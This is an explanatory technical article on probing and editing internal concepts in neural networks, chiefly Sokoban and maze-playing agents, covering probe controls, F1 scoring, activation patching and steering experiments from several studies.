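# Probing grid-world agents and language models: how spatial layout makes internal concepts easier to find and check

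## What a probe measures and what makes a concept a good target

Probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network holds. A researcher chooses some property of the input, records the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from those numbers. Researchers first probed image classifiers and language-processing models, and later agents that act in grid worlds, which are simulated environments laid out as a board of squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The probe uses the numbers at one position in the agent's network to predict the direction in which a box will later leave the matching square.

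Claims about what a language model represents are often harder to establish than claims about a grid-world agent. Part of the difference may come from the layout of the board, and part from the rules of the game, which determine the right answer. To separate the two, we need to know what a probe's score means, which is not obvious.

### Where the activations are

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and their arrangement depends on the kind of network.

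A convolutional network arranges its activations as a stack of grids, called channels, each with one number per position. It computes each number from a small patch of the layer below, using the same weights at every position. The Sokoban agent has three such layers, each with 32 channels of 8 by 8 positions, the same size as the board. The layers are recurrent, meaning that each one carries a store of activations, its cell state, from one step to the next. A layer's cell state therefore has 64 positions, one for each square of the board, with 32 numbers at each position. The position corresponding to a square is the first place to look for the agent's information about that square, but whether the agent keeps it there has to be tested.

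A transformer language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It maintains a vector for every token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Attention copies information from earlier tokens' vectors into later ones. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, with 8 layers and 512 numbers per vector, on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They described its activations as a grid of layers by time steps. A language model therefore has a grid too, but its axes are depth and token order. A fact about something the text describes has no reserved position in this grid. It might be stored at the word that names the thing, at the full stop, or across several tokens.

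### What a probe does

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the simplest version. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector *h* by a matrix of learned weights *W*, adds a learned vector *b*, and converts the result into probabilities over the possible labels:

p = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Each row of *W* is a direction in activation space, and the score for a label depends on how far *h* extends along that label's direction. Training the probe changes only *W* and *b*, not the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. A multilayer probe has one or more hidden layers between the activations and the output, so it can also detect information that no single direction carries.

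A probe's score measures how easily a simple classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Processing cannot add information about the input, so the pixels of a photograph hold at least as much about its subject as any later layer does. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier with fifty layers, Alain and Bengio's probes mislabelled 99 per cent of validation images at the input and 31 per cent at the deepest layer they probed. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image data, which contains no less information but is much harder for a person to interpret.

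A probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers score it on separate test data. In a game, the training and test data should come from different episodes, because the board barely changes from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate collection of levels.

### Accuracy and macro F1

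Accuracy, the share of test examples that a probe labels correctly, is misleading when one label dominates. This happens on a Sokoban board, where the agent never visits many of the squares. If the agent will visit 10 of 100 squares, a probe that always answers "never" is right on 90 of them but identifies none of the squares the agent will visit. A probe that identifies 8 of those 10 squares and wrongly marks 4 others is right on 94, so its accuracy is only four percentage points higher.

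The F1 score separates the two. For one label, it is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Probe | Accuracy | F1, "never" | F1, "visited" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "never" | 90% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Finds 8 of 10, with 4 false alarms | 94% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

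Bush and colleagues encountered this with a probe that had to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, using only what the raw board shows at that square. It scored 0.90 on the label "never", zero on three of the four directions and 0.23 on the fourth, for an average of about 0.23 across the five labels. The same kind of probe on the agent's third layer scored between 0.80 and 0.98 on every label.

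### Controls on the probe

That comparison with the raw board is a control. If a probe does as well on the input as on the activations, the network's processing has not made the concept easier to read. Both probes need to take input from the same number of squares, because a probe with a wider input can compute part of the answer itself. When Bush and colleagues widened the raw-board probe from one square to a 3-by-3 patch, its F1 on the four directions rose to between 0.33 and 0.35.

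A probe on an untrained network measures what the architecture provides before any learning. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through layers with random weights cut a probe's error from 8 per cent to 2. This matters a good deal for board games, because even an untrained convolutional network passes each square's contents to the matching position.

The third control tests the probe's capacity to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and retrained the probes. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A linear probe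 scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The two are about equally accurate on real tags, but the second is much better at learning random ones, so its selectivity is only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

Random labels are a less precise control than this suggests. Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control does not resemble language, because "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and pure memorisation is the best strategy. Experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) showed that accuracy on the control drops substantially when the probe is applied to a randomised model, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Belinkov pointed out in his review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that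 it is also unclear how to apply the control to properties of whole sentences.

More recent work designs the control around the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a language model's hidden states. A probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the sequence, so one of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a ranking score where chance is 0.5. Board games have a similar shortcut. A box in a corner can never leave it, so a probe that recovers only a square's location gets some labels right.

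The last control is to keep the probe small. Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their multilayer probe from 1,000 units to 10, and selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Bush and colleagues relied mainly on 1x1 probes, which receive the activations at one position and reuse the same weights at every position. With 32 channels and five labels, such a probe has 160 weights. A small probe is the better test of whether information is present in a simple form, which matters for locating a concept and then editing it. Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present, and they are right if the goal is to measure that amount.

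### From reading to editing

None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. The probe's training is separate from the network's, and the network's own task does not affect the probe's score.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover information an encoder doesn't need for its task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. A probe recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50, compared with 82.9 per cent for an encoder trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. Replacing these with random vectors in a similar encoder, trained on the full data, lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to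 61.4 per cent.

Researchers therefore intervene in the network. In ablation, they remove a component's information and measure what gets worse. Setting activations to zero is a crude way to do this, because it can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Replacing them with their mean, or with values from another input, disturbs the network less. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property instead of a component. They trained a linear probe on the final layer of the language model BERT, deleted the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label.

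The results depended heavily on the property. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1 per cent of the time, against 59.3 per cent for always guessing the most common label, yet deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy (94.0 per cent before, 94.2 after). Deleting detailed parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1 per cent to 12.3, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5. A little over half of the total loss therefore depended on the particular directions deleted, and the rest came from deleting that many directions of any kind. For grammatical relations between words, the deletion removed 738 directions and left accuracy at 7.1 per cent, close to the 12.3 per cent left by deleting random ones. BERT may still use information about phrase beginnings, because earlier layers may have used it before it was deleted.

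Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose two boards differ by a single wall and the agent moves differently on them. Copying activations from the first run into the second, one position at a time, shows which of them account for the different move. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), distinguished two directions of patching. Putting activations from an altered input into the normal run tests whether they are necessary for the behaviour, and putting normal activations into the altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. If a network stores two copies of a fact and either is enough, restoring one copy restores the behaviour even though corrupting one copy has no effect. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice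 of altered input and of measure can also change the conclusion. Used alongside a probe, patching gives evidence about where the network holds the information its behaviour depends on. It requires a well-chosen pair of inputs but no label for the concept.

Steering writes a value into the network. With a linear probe, the edit follows directly from the probe's weights. If *g* is the activation vector at a position and *w* is the probe's direction for some label, the researcher replaces *g* with

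*g*′ = *g* + *αw*

where *α* sets the strength. Too small an *α* has no effect, and too large a one pushes the activations outside their normal range, where any odd behaviour might follow. Bush and colleagues compared their edits with edits that used random vectors of similar length. Steering is a more demanding test than ablation because it predicts a particular new behaviour, and a damaged network is unlikely to produce that behaviour by accident.

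### Three requirements for a target

A probing target consists of a concept, a rule for labeling it, and the place in the network where one looks for it. Checking the target properly requires a rule that gives the concept's correct value for every input, a known place to read and edit, and a prediction of how the edit will change the network's behavior.

One concept a probe can look for is the direction in which the next box to leave a particular square in the middle of a Sokoban board will go. A program can label the square "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never" by letting the agent finish the episode and looking up what happened. The probe reads the 32 activations at the matching position of a given layer. The concept also gives a definite prediction about behavior. If a box can reach a target by a short route or a long one, writing "never" into the squares of the short route, and the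 first direction of the long route into the box's own square, should make the agent push the box the long way round, which anyone can check by watching the game.

In the sentence "I posted the letter this morning," tense is a fair target for a probe. Grammar supplies the label, and the token "posted" is a sensible first place to look, although later tokens may also carry the tense. The effect of an edit is less predictable, because a model that treated the sentence as being about the future could continue it in many ways. Whether the speaker is lying is a worse target. The label depends on what happened to the letter and what the speaker believed, and no program can compute either from the words. No single token is the natural place to look, and it is hard to say in advance which continuation would show that an edit had worked.

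## How a convolutional network keeps a separate place for each square

We can use a probe at one position in a network to study one square of the board only if the position and the square stay aligned from the input to the layer that the probe reads. A convolutional network can keep them aligned because a layer can output a grid the same size as its input. This depends on a few design choices, and some common ones break the alignment.

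### What one layer computes

The weights that a convolutional layer reuses at every position form a small block called the kernel. Write *x*(*m*, *r*, *s*) for the number in input channel *m* at row *r* and column *s*. With a kernel three positions wide and three high, the number in output channel *k* at the same row and column is

*y*(*k*, *r*, *s*) = *b*(*k*) + Σ *W*(*k*, *m*, *u*, *v*) · *x*(*m*, *r* + *u*, *s* + *v*)

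The sum runs over all input channels and over the values −1, 0 and 1 for both *u* and *v*, so it covers the position and its eight neighbours.

Suppose one input channel holds 1 at every wall and 0 elsewhere. A kernel with a weight of 1 on the right-hand neighbour in that channel, and 0 everywhere else, outputs 1 only at positions whose squares have a wall to their right. The weights depend on the offsets *u* and *v* but not on *r* and *s*, so the layer applies the same test at every position. A convolutional layer between two grids of 32 channels needs 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights, plus 32 *b* terms. On an 8-by-8 board, a layer that connected every number in one grid to every number in the other would need about 4.2 million weights.

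When the kernel is centered on a square at the edge of the board, part of it falls outside. Zero padding fills that space with a ring of zeros around the grid. An 8 by 8 board becomes 10 by 10, and a kernel of width 3 fits along each side in 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 positions, so the output has the same height and width as the input. Without padding, the output would shrink to 6 by 6, and after three such layers only 2 by 2 positions would remain.

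Each further layer widens the area of the board that can affect the numbers at a position. This area is a 3-by-3 patch in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second, and 2*n* + 1 squares on each side in the *n*th. Opposite corners of an 8-by-8 board are seven squares apart in each direction, so after seven layers the whole board can affect the numbers at every position. Each position still corresponds to the same square. A prediction such as "the next box to leave this square will go left" needs both the fixed position and the wider area, because it is about one square but depends on walls and targets elsewhere.

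### Three layers and three ticks

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent layer that multiplies its contents by learned gates to control what it stores. A ConvLSTM computes those gates by convolution.

The board reaches the agent as seven channels, one for each state a square can be in: wall, floor, box, agent, target, box on a target, or agent on a target. An encoder, which is an ordinary convolution, turns these into 32 channels. The three ConvLSTM layers follow. Besides its cell state *c*, each stores an output *h* of the same size, and it updates both every time it runs. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, give the update for a DRC of the same size that also plays Sokoban. Let *z* be a stack of three inputs: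 the encoder's output, the output of the layer below, and the layer's own output from its previous run. Then

*i* = tanh(*W*₁ ∗ *z* + *b*₁)

*j* = σ(*W*₂ ∗ *z* + *b*₂)

*f* = σ(*W*₃ ∗ *z* + *b*₃)

*o* = tanh(*W*₄ ∗ *z* + *b*₄)

*c*ₙ = *f* ⊙ *c*ₙ₋₁ + *i* ⊙ *j*

*h*ₙ = *o* ⊙ tanh(*c*ₙ)

Here ∗ is a convolution with 3-by-3 kernels, and ⊙ multiplies two grids number by number. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. The grid *i* holds the new content, *j* sets how much of it enters the cell state, *f* sets how much of the old cell state is kept, and *o* sets what the layer passes on.

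The convolutions can move information by one square at most, and the multiplications cannot move it. If *f* is near 1 and *j* is near 0 at some position, the cell state there stays as it was, so the layer can hold a fact about a square in place for as long as needed. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed made little use of this. When they replaced the cell state with its mean at the start of every step of the game, performance fell by about 21 per cent, and doing the same to *f* reduced it by under 3 per cent. Replacing *h*, or any of the other gates, left the agent unable to solve any level. Most of what this agent carried from one step to the next therefore travelled through *h*, which passes through a kernel every time, so that information stays at its square only if training has produced kernels that keep it there.

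At every step of the game, the agent runs through its three layers three times. Each pass is called a tick, and DRC(3,3) means three layers and three ticks. Each layer has its own weights and reuses them at every tick. At the start of a new tick, the bottom layer receives the top layer's output as the input that other layers get from the layer below, so one step amounts to nine layers in sequence. Nine 3-by-3 kernels could carry information nine squares, more than enough to cross the board. In practice, the agent's plans spread more slowly. On a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw them extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

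### Why local rules favour local storage

Pushing a box to the right involves three squares in a row: the agent's, the box's and the one beyond. A 3-by-3 kernel centred on the box covers all three. Bush and colleagues argued that because a square's next state depends on its neighbours, an agent that plans in Sokoban would more naturally use square-level concepts than descriptions of the whole board.

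Limited memory is another reason to store a plan square by square. A list of moves grows with the route, but the network has a fixed number of channels and performs the same computation at every position. It can store a route of any length if each square along the way holds only the direction in which to leave it. A kernel can then extend the route locally by detecting "right" at one square and writing "right" at the next. Taufeeque and colleagues found such kernels in the trained weights. Some extend a route forward from a box, others extend it backward from a target, and weaker ones make it turn a corner. They also found a kernel that takes the squares from which a box will move down and copies them into a channel for the agent's own downward moves, shifted up by one square because the agent must stand above the box to push it down.

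Shared weights also favour representing a concept the same way at every square. The kernel that extends a rightward route has the same weights at all 64 positions of an 8-by-8 board, so it works everywhere only if "right" is the same direction in the space of 32 channel values at each position. If the network used one direction for "right" in the top left of the board and another in the bottom right, every kernel that uses the concept would have to handle both, and the second direction would use up channel capacity. Away from the edges, a purely convolutional layer also gives identical outputs for squares with identical surroundings, so their representations start out the same.

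These are reasons to expect training to find such a code, but they don't prove that it will. If it does, a probe can use the same weights for every square, and a researcher can write the same value at any position by adding the same 32 numbers there.

### Counting the probe's weights

For an 8-by-8 board, a network with 32 channels has 64 × 32 = 2,048 activations in each layer's cell state. A probe that assigns one of five labels to each square has 64 × 5 = 320 outputs. The number of weights in the probe depends on what the researcher assumes about the layout.

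| Linear probe | Activations read for each square | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1x1, shared by all squares | 32 | 32 × 5 = 160 |
| 3x3, shared by all squares | 288 | 288 × 5 = 1,440 |
| 1x1, with separate weights for each square | 32 | 64 × 160 = 10,240 |
| Whole state to all squares | 2,048 | 2,048 × 320 = 655,360 |

Assuming that each square's information sits at its own position reduces the last number by a factor of 64, to 10,240. Assuming that every position uses the same code reduces it by another factor of 64, to 160. A shared 1x1 probe is a convolution with a kernel of width one, and Bush and colleagues implemented their probes that way.

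Neither saving applies to a concept about the whole board rather than a single square, such as which of five actions the agent would take a given number of steps later. To predict that action, Bush and colleagues gave the probe the entire cell state, so it needed 2,048 × 5 = 10,240 weights for a single prediction.

Sharing one probe across squares also gives it more training data, because each board supplies 64 labelled examples. The training set in that study had about 106,600 boards, or 6.8 million squares, to fit 32 weights per label. A probe that reads the whole state would have to fit 2,048 weights per output from the same 106,600 boards, or about 52 boards per weight. These counts overstate the advantage of sharing, because neighbouring squares are similar to each other, as are successive boards, but the advantage is still large.

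### Where the correspondence weakens

A convolutional layer can move its kernel two positions at a time, or a network can keep only the largest number in each two-by-two block. Either kind of downsampling reduces an 8-by-8 grid to 4 by 4, so each position stands for four squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 15 convolutional layers that guides an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels of 16 by 16, while the game grid is 25 by 25, so each position covers a little over one and a half squares in each direction. To find which part of the maze an edited position referred to, Mini and colleagues scaled the coordinates from one grid to the other. This is precise enough for a concept like the rough location of the cheese, and they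 could often redirect the agent by editing one position. It would work less well for a push direction, which can change from one square to the next, because a single position may cover both a corridor and the wall beside it.

Pooling weakens the correspondence between positions and squares without changing the size of the grid. At every tick, each layer of the DRC takes the mean and the maximum of each channel of its own previous output over the whole board, mixes them linearly, and feeds the result back in at every position. After one tick, the numbers at any position can reflect a property of the whole board, so finding a concept at a position with a probe doesn't show that the concept belongs to that square. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, four channels first mark the agent's next move at the square where the agent stands. Pooling then spreads the move to every position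 in four other channels. A probe for "the agent will go up next" could therefore succeed in a corner that the agent never visits.

In the version of the DRC that Bush and colleagues describe, the mixing step also has separate weights for each position. It turns 64 pooled numbers into all 2,048 values of a grid, so the same summary of the board can affect each square differently. The zeros around the edge also let the network treat positions differently, because they occur only next to the border.

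The match between grid positions and board squares ends where the network flattens its grids. To choose a single action, an agent usually lists all the activations in its grids and connects each one to every unit of an ordinary layer. The DRC in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) takes in a 10-by-10 board, including the outer walls. Its last grid holds 3,200 numbers, which feed into 256 units through 819,200 weights, well over half of the network's 1.29 million parameters. Each of the 256 units can combine information from the entire board, and none of them corresponds to a particular square. Researchers can still probe these units for square-level concepts, but the probe needs separate weights for every square, and an edit to one unit has no particular location on the board.

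### Playing larger levels

Flattening also ties the agent to one board size. A 13 by 17 board produces 7,072 numbers, but the list of weights has room for only 3,200. The convolutional layers don't have this limit because they apply the same kernels at every position. Neither does the pooling step in this DRC, which combines the mean and maximum separately for each channel and has no weights for particular positions.

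Taufeeque and colleagues therefore kept the convolutional layers unchanged and replaced everything after them with a small substitute. It applies four linear probes to the top layer's activations at each position, and each probe scores one of the four possible moves. For each probe, the substitute then calculates the mean score over the whole board, the maximum score, and the share of positions where the score is positive. A move's total is the weighted sum of these three numbers plus a constant for that move. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted the three weights and the constants on 3,000 levels to match the original layers' choices. The substitute has 135 parameters, and it chose the same move as the original layers 77.9 per cent of the time on validation levels of medium difficulty.

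This substitute let the agent play boards of any size without further training of its convolutional layers. In a public collection of levels made for people, it solved 64 of the 484 levels with both sides longer than 10 squares, 38 of the 203 with one side longer than 10, and 221 of the 486 that fit within 10 by 10. The largest it solved measured 14 by 27 and 18 by 21, nearly four times the area of the training boards. Difficulty partly explains the lower success rate on large boards. Among the larger levels, the agent solved 74 per cent of those in the Sokoban Jr. 1 collection and 3 per cent of those in XSokoban, and it generally did better on collections that people find easier.

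Kernels and probes fitted on 10-by-10 boards gave usable answers at positions that did not exist during training, which supports the idea of a shared code. The direct evidence concerns only the next move, which pooling spreads across the board anyway. But to solve a puzzle on a larger board, the layers underneath must also have computed much of the route on that board.

The agent could extend a route only up to a certain distance. Taufeeque and colleagues built zigzag levels in which a box must travel up and down long alleys. The agent solved them up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, no matter how many extra steps it had to compute before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues later traced this failure to the kernels that extend a route. The activations that represent the route fade as it gets longer, and training on small boards had made the kernels only as strong as those boards required.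 Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. In a different level, enlarged to 40 by 40, a factor of 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere on the board changed erratically.

### Checking that the positions match

Even with a position for every square, a network could spread a concept over several neighbouring positions or collect facts about the whole board at the agent's own square. Bush and colleagues assume that the network stores information about each square at that square's position. They consider this plausible for convolutional agents that play Atari games but unlikely for agents without spatial layers, such as those that control simulated robots. For agents without spatial layers, a probe would have to read all of a layer's activations.

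A channel can keep the shape of the board without lining up with it exactly. For example, a network can store a channel one square too high and behave the same, as long as the kernels that read it look one square up to compensate. To measure these offsets in their agent, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's future moves, shifting these by up to two squares in each direction and keeping the shift that fit best. Only 25 of the 96 channels lined up with the board without a shift, and all but one of the others were off by at most one square vertically, horizontally or both. The agent's encoder may be part of the cause, because its 4-by-4 kernels have no central position.

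At each position in that agent's network, the 32 channels hold information about four or five different squares. A 1x1 probe at the position matching a square will miss some of the network's information about that square, and an edit there will partly affect the neighbouring squares. Shifting each channel back into place before probing avoids both problems.

An easier check is to compare probes of different widths. If a network spreads a concept over neighbouring positions, a 3x3 probe should do much better than a 1x1 probe on the same layer. The same comparison on the raw board again serves as a control. Bush and colleagues tried probes up to 7x7, and widening them helped much less on their agent's cell state than on the raw board.

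## Reading, removing and editing concepts in Sokoban and maze agents

When a network's positions line up with the squares of a board, a researcher can pick a square, read from the network what the agent will do there, edit that concept and see whether the agent's play changes to match. Researchers have tried this on two Sokoban agents and one maze agent. Reading concepts was generally easier than editing them, but the gap varied widely between concepts.

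### Labels taken from the finished game

Bush and colleagues chose two concepts, defined for each square, that together describe how their agent will solve a level. Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Bush and colleagues took the labels from the finished episode because a level can have several solutions, and the labels depend on which one the agent uses. Suppose a box leaves some square only once, when the agent pushes it right on its twelfth move. That square's label is "right" for the first twelve boards and "never" from then on.

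This rule always assigns a label, but the label records what the agent did, which may differ from what it planned earlier. If the network first represents a plan to push a box down and later replaces it with a plan to push the box right, the label is "right" throughout, and a probe that correctly read the early plan would be marked wrong. The rule also allows only one label per square at a time, although two boxes may leave the same square in different directions at different times.

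### Reading a plan square by square

The probes read the cell state after the last of the three ticks, with a separate probe for each layer. Probes on all three layers did far better than probes on the raw board. The differences between layers were small, with the second slightly ahead of the first.

Together, the readings for all the squares show the whole solution. In most of the levels that Bush and colleagues illustrated, the decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets, usually with a flaw such as one missing direction. A 1x1 probe labels each square without seeing the labels it gives to neighbouring squares, so it cannot join the directions into routes itself, and the network must already have coordinated them.

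The same probes can follow a plan as it forms. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and read both concepts after each tick. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks, so the readings increasingly matched what the agent did later. In individual levels, the probes also showed where on the board the plan was changing. Some planned routes grew outwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and in one level the plan swapped the targets of two boxes. These are selected examples, so they show that such revisions happen but not how often.

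They also examined the agent at 50 points early in its training, a million steps apart. The better the probes could read the two concepts, the more additional levels the agent could solve when given five idle steps at the start. Both numbers might rise simply because the agent was getting better at Sokoban, so the correlation is weaker evidence than an edit would be.

In a 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues probed a second DRC agent using the hard levels of Boxoban, a standard collection of Sokoban puzzles. Their probes read the cell state and output of all three layers, a total of 192 numbers at each position. The probe for box directions predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. It also helped to explain why this agent sometimes walks in a circle. The decoded plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that the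 agent gains computing time by putting off moves that it could not undo.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether their agent uses the two concepts, Bush and colleagues designed levels that offer a short route and a long one. In one type, all the boxes and targets are in the same part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the other type, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth box to its target by either route. They drew 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected each level to make eight versions, giving 200 levels per type. The unedited agent takes the short route.

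To steer the agent, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for a label, unscaled, to the cell state at one position per edit. They added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step, and the vector for the direction that starts the long route until the agent or the box had made that first move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from random probes, scaled to about the same length. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over five probes.

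| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| Second | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| Third | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random probes did surprisingly well at changing the agent's route, probably because these levels have only two sensible routes, so any edit that disrupts the short one leaves only the long one. With averages near 30 per cent and standard deviations this large, at least one of the five random vectors in each layer must have made the agent take the long route on more than half of the levels. The results for box routes in the third layer are therefore the most convincing, since the trained probes succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and the random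 ones almost never did.

The box results also show that reading a concept accurately from a layer does not guarantee that editing it there will work. The probes could read box directions about equally well in all three layers, yet edits to the first layer worked much less often than edits to the third.

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, after a successful edit the probe's readings also changed at squares they had not edited, and came to trace the long route. We would expect this if the edit had changed the computation that builds the plan, whereas an edit that only forced a single move would have left the rest of the old plan in place.

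### Accurate probes with little control

These specially designed levels always had a second route that worked. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to edit any step of a plan on ordinary hard levels, and found that this needed a more precise method. Their edit makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's score for a label up to a chosen value *α*. If *h* is the activation vector and *p* is the probe's vector for the label, the edited activations are

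*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*) · *p* / ‖*p*‖²

The score is *h*·*p*, and the smallest change to *h* that raises it by a given amount is along *p*. Adding all of *p* raises the score by ‖*p*‖², so the formula adds only the fraction needed to reach *α*. For example, if *h* = (1, 0) and *p* = (3, 4), the score is 3 and ‖*p*‖² is 25. Raising the score to 10 requires adding 7/25 of *p*, which gives *h*′ = (1.84, 1.12). Adding all of *p*, as Bush and colleagues did with their probes, would raise it to 28. If the score is already above *α*, the formula leaves *h* unchanged. When the concept is a direction, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other four labels to zero.

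They counted how often an edit changed the agent's action in the intended way. The average effect counts every attempted change separately. For the best-case effect, they tried all three alternatives in each state and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious deadlock, meaning a box stuck where it can no longer reach a target. They tested four concepts, including two board-level ones: which box the agent will move next and which target comes next.

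| Concept | Probe's F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 0.864 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 0.723 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.742 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.543 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but edits with either seldom worked. Only box direction gave both an accurate reading and substantial control. Agent direction has a separate value at every square, yet edits to it did hardly better than edits to the board-level concepts, which have no fixed place, so a place on the board is not enough to make a concept controllable.

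Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits to box direction seemed to fail when they would have caused a simple deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to leave that wall to reach the target. If so, other information in the network sometimes overrides the edit, and the box probe may still have found the right representation. The best-case figures do not show how common this is, because three attempts would succeed more often than one even if deadlocks played no part. Three independent attempts that each worked 49.3 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in 87 per cent of states, slightly more than the measured 82.5 per cent. For each of the other three concepts, the same calculation comes within a percentage point of the best-case figure.

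The edits also tended to wear off. When Taufeeque and colleagues pushed the agent towards a worse plan and then stopped editing, it usually found and followed a better one, but they could make it stick to one of two equally good plans. They suggest that editing only the current square of the box, target or agent leaves contradictory information at other squares. The agent also sees the real board again at every step, which gives it the information to rebuild the original plan. Bush and colleagues kept writing "never" into the short route throughout each episode, which may partly explain why their edits lasted.

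Bush and colleagues sent their agent along a chosen route at least 90 per cent of the time, whereas edits to agent direction in the second study changed the agent's move in 7.1 per cent of cases. Differences between the experiments help to reconcile these results. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited several squares on levels where an alternative route was available, while the edits in the second study targeted a single square in the middle of a hard level and were meant to produce one different move. The concepts also differ slightly, since the first concerns how the agent enters a square and the second how it leaves.

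Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for a representation of each plan's value, meaning how well the agent could expect to do by following that plan, but did not find one. They took this as weak evidence that the agent does not compare complete plans and choose the best. The evidence can only be weak because a plan's value does not belong to a particular square. A failed probe could therefore mean that the value is absent, that it takes a form the probe cannot read, or that the researcher looked in the wrong place.

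### Channels that carry the plan

Taufeeque and several of the same colleagues later found they could read this agent's plan without a probe. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the published version of *Interpreting learned search*, they inspected all 96 channels of the agent's three layers and labelled most of them by hand. In a channel for rightward box moves, for instance, activation is strong at the squares from which a box will later move right.

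To test the labels, they edited the channels in 10,000 game steps and counted how often they could make the agent take a different move that they had chosen. This measure is based on the best-case effect from the 2024 study.

| What the channels represent | Number of channels | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 | 53.2% |
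| Moves in several directions combined | 29 | – |
| The agent's next move, marked at its own square | 4 | 98.9% |
| The agent's next move, spread over the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | – |
| No label found | 21 | – |

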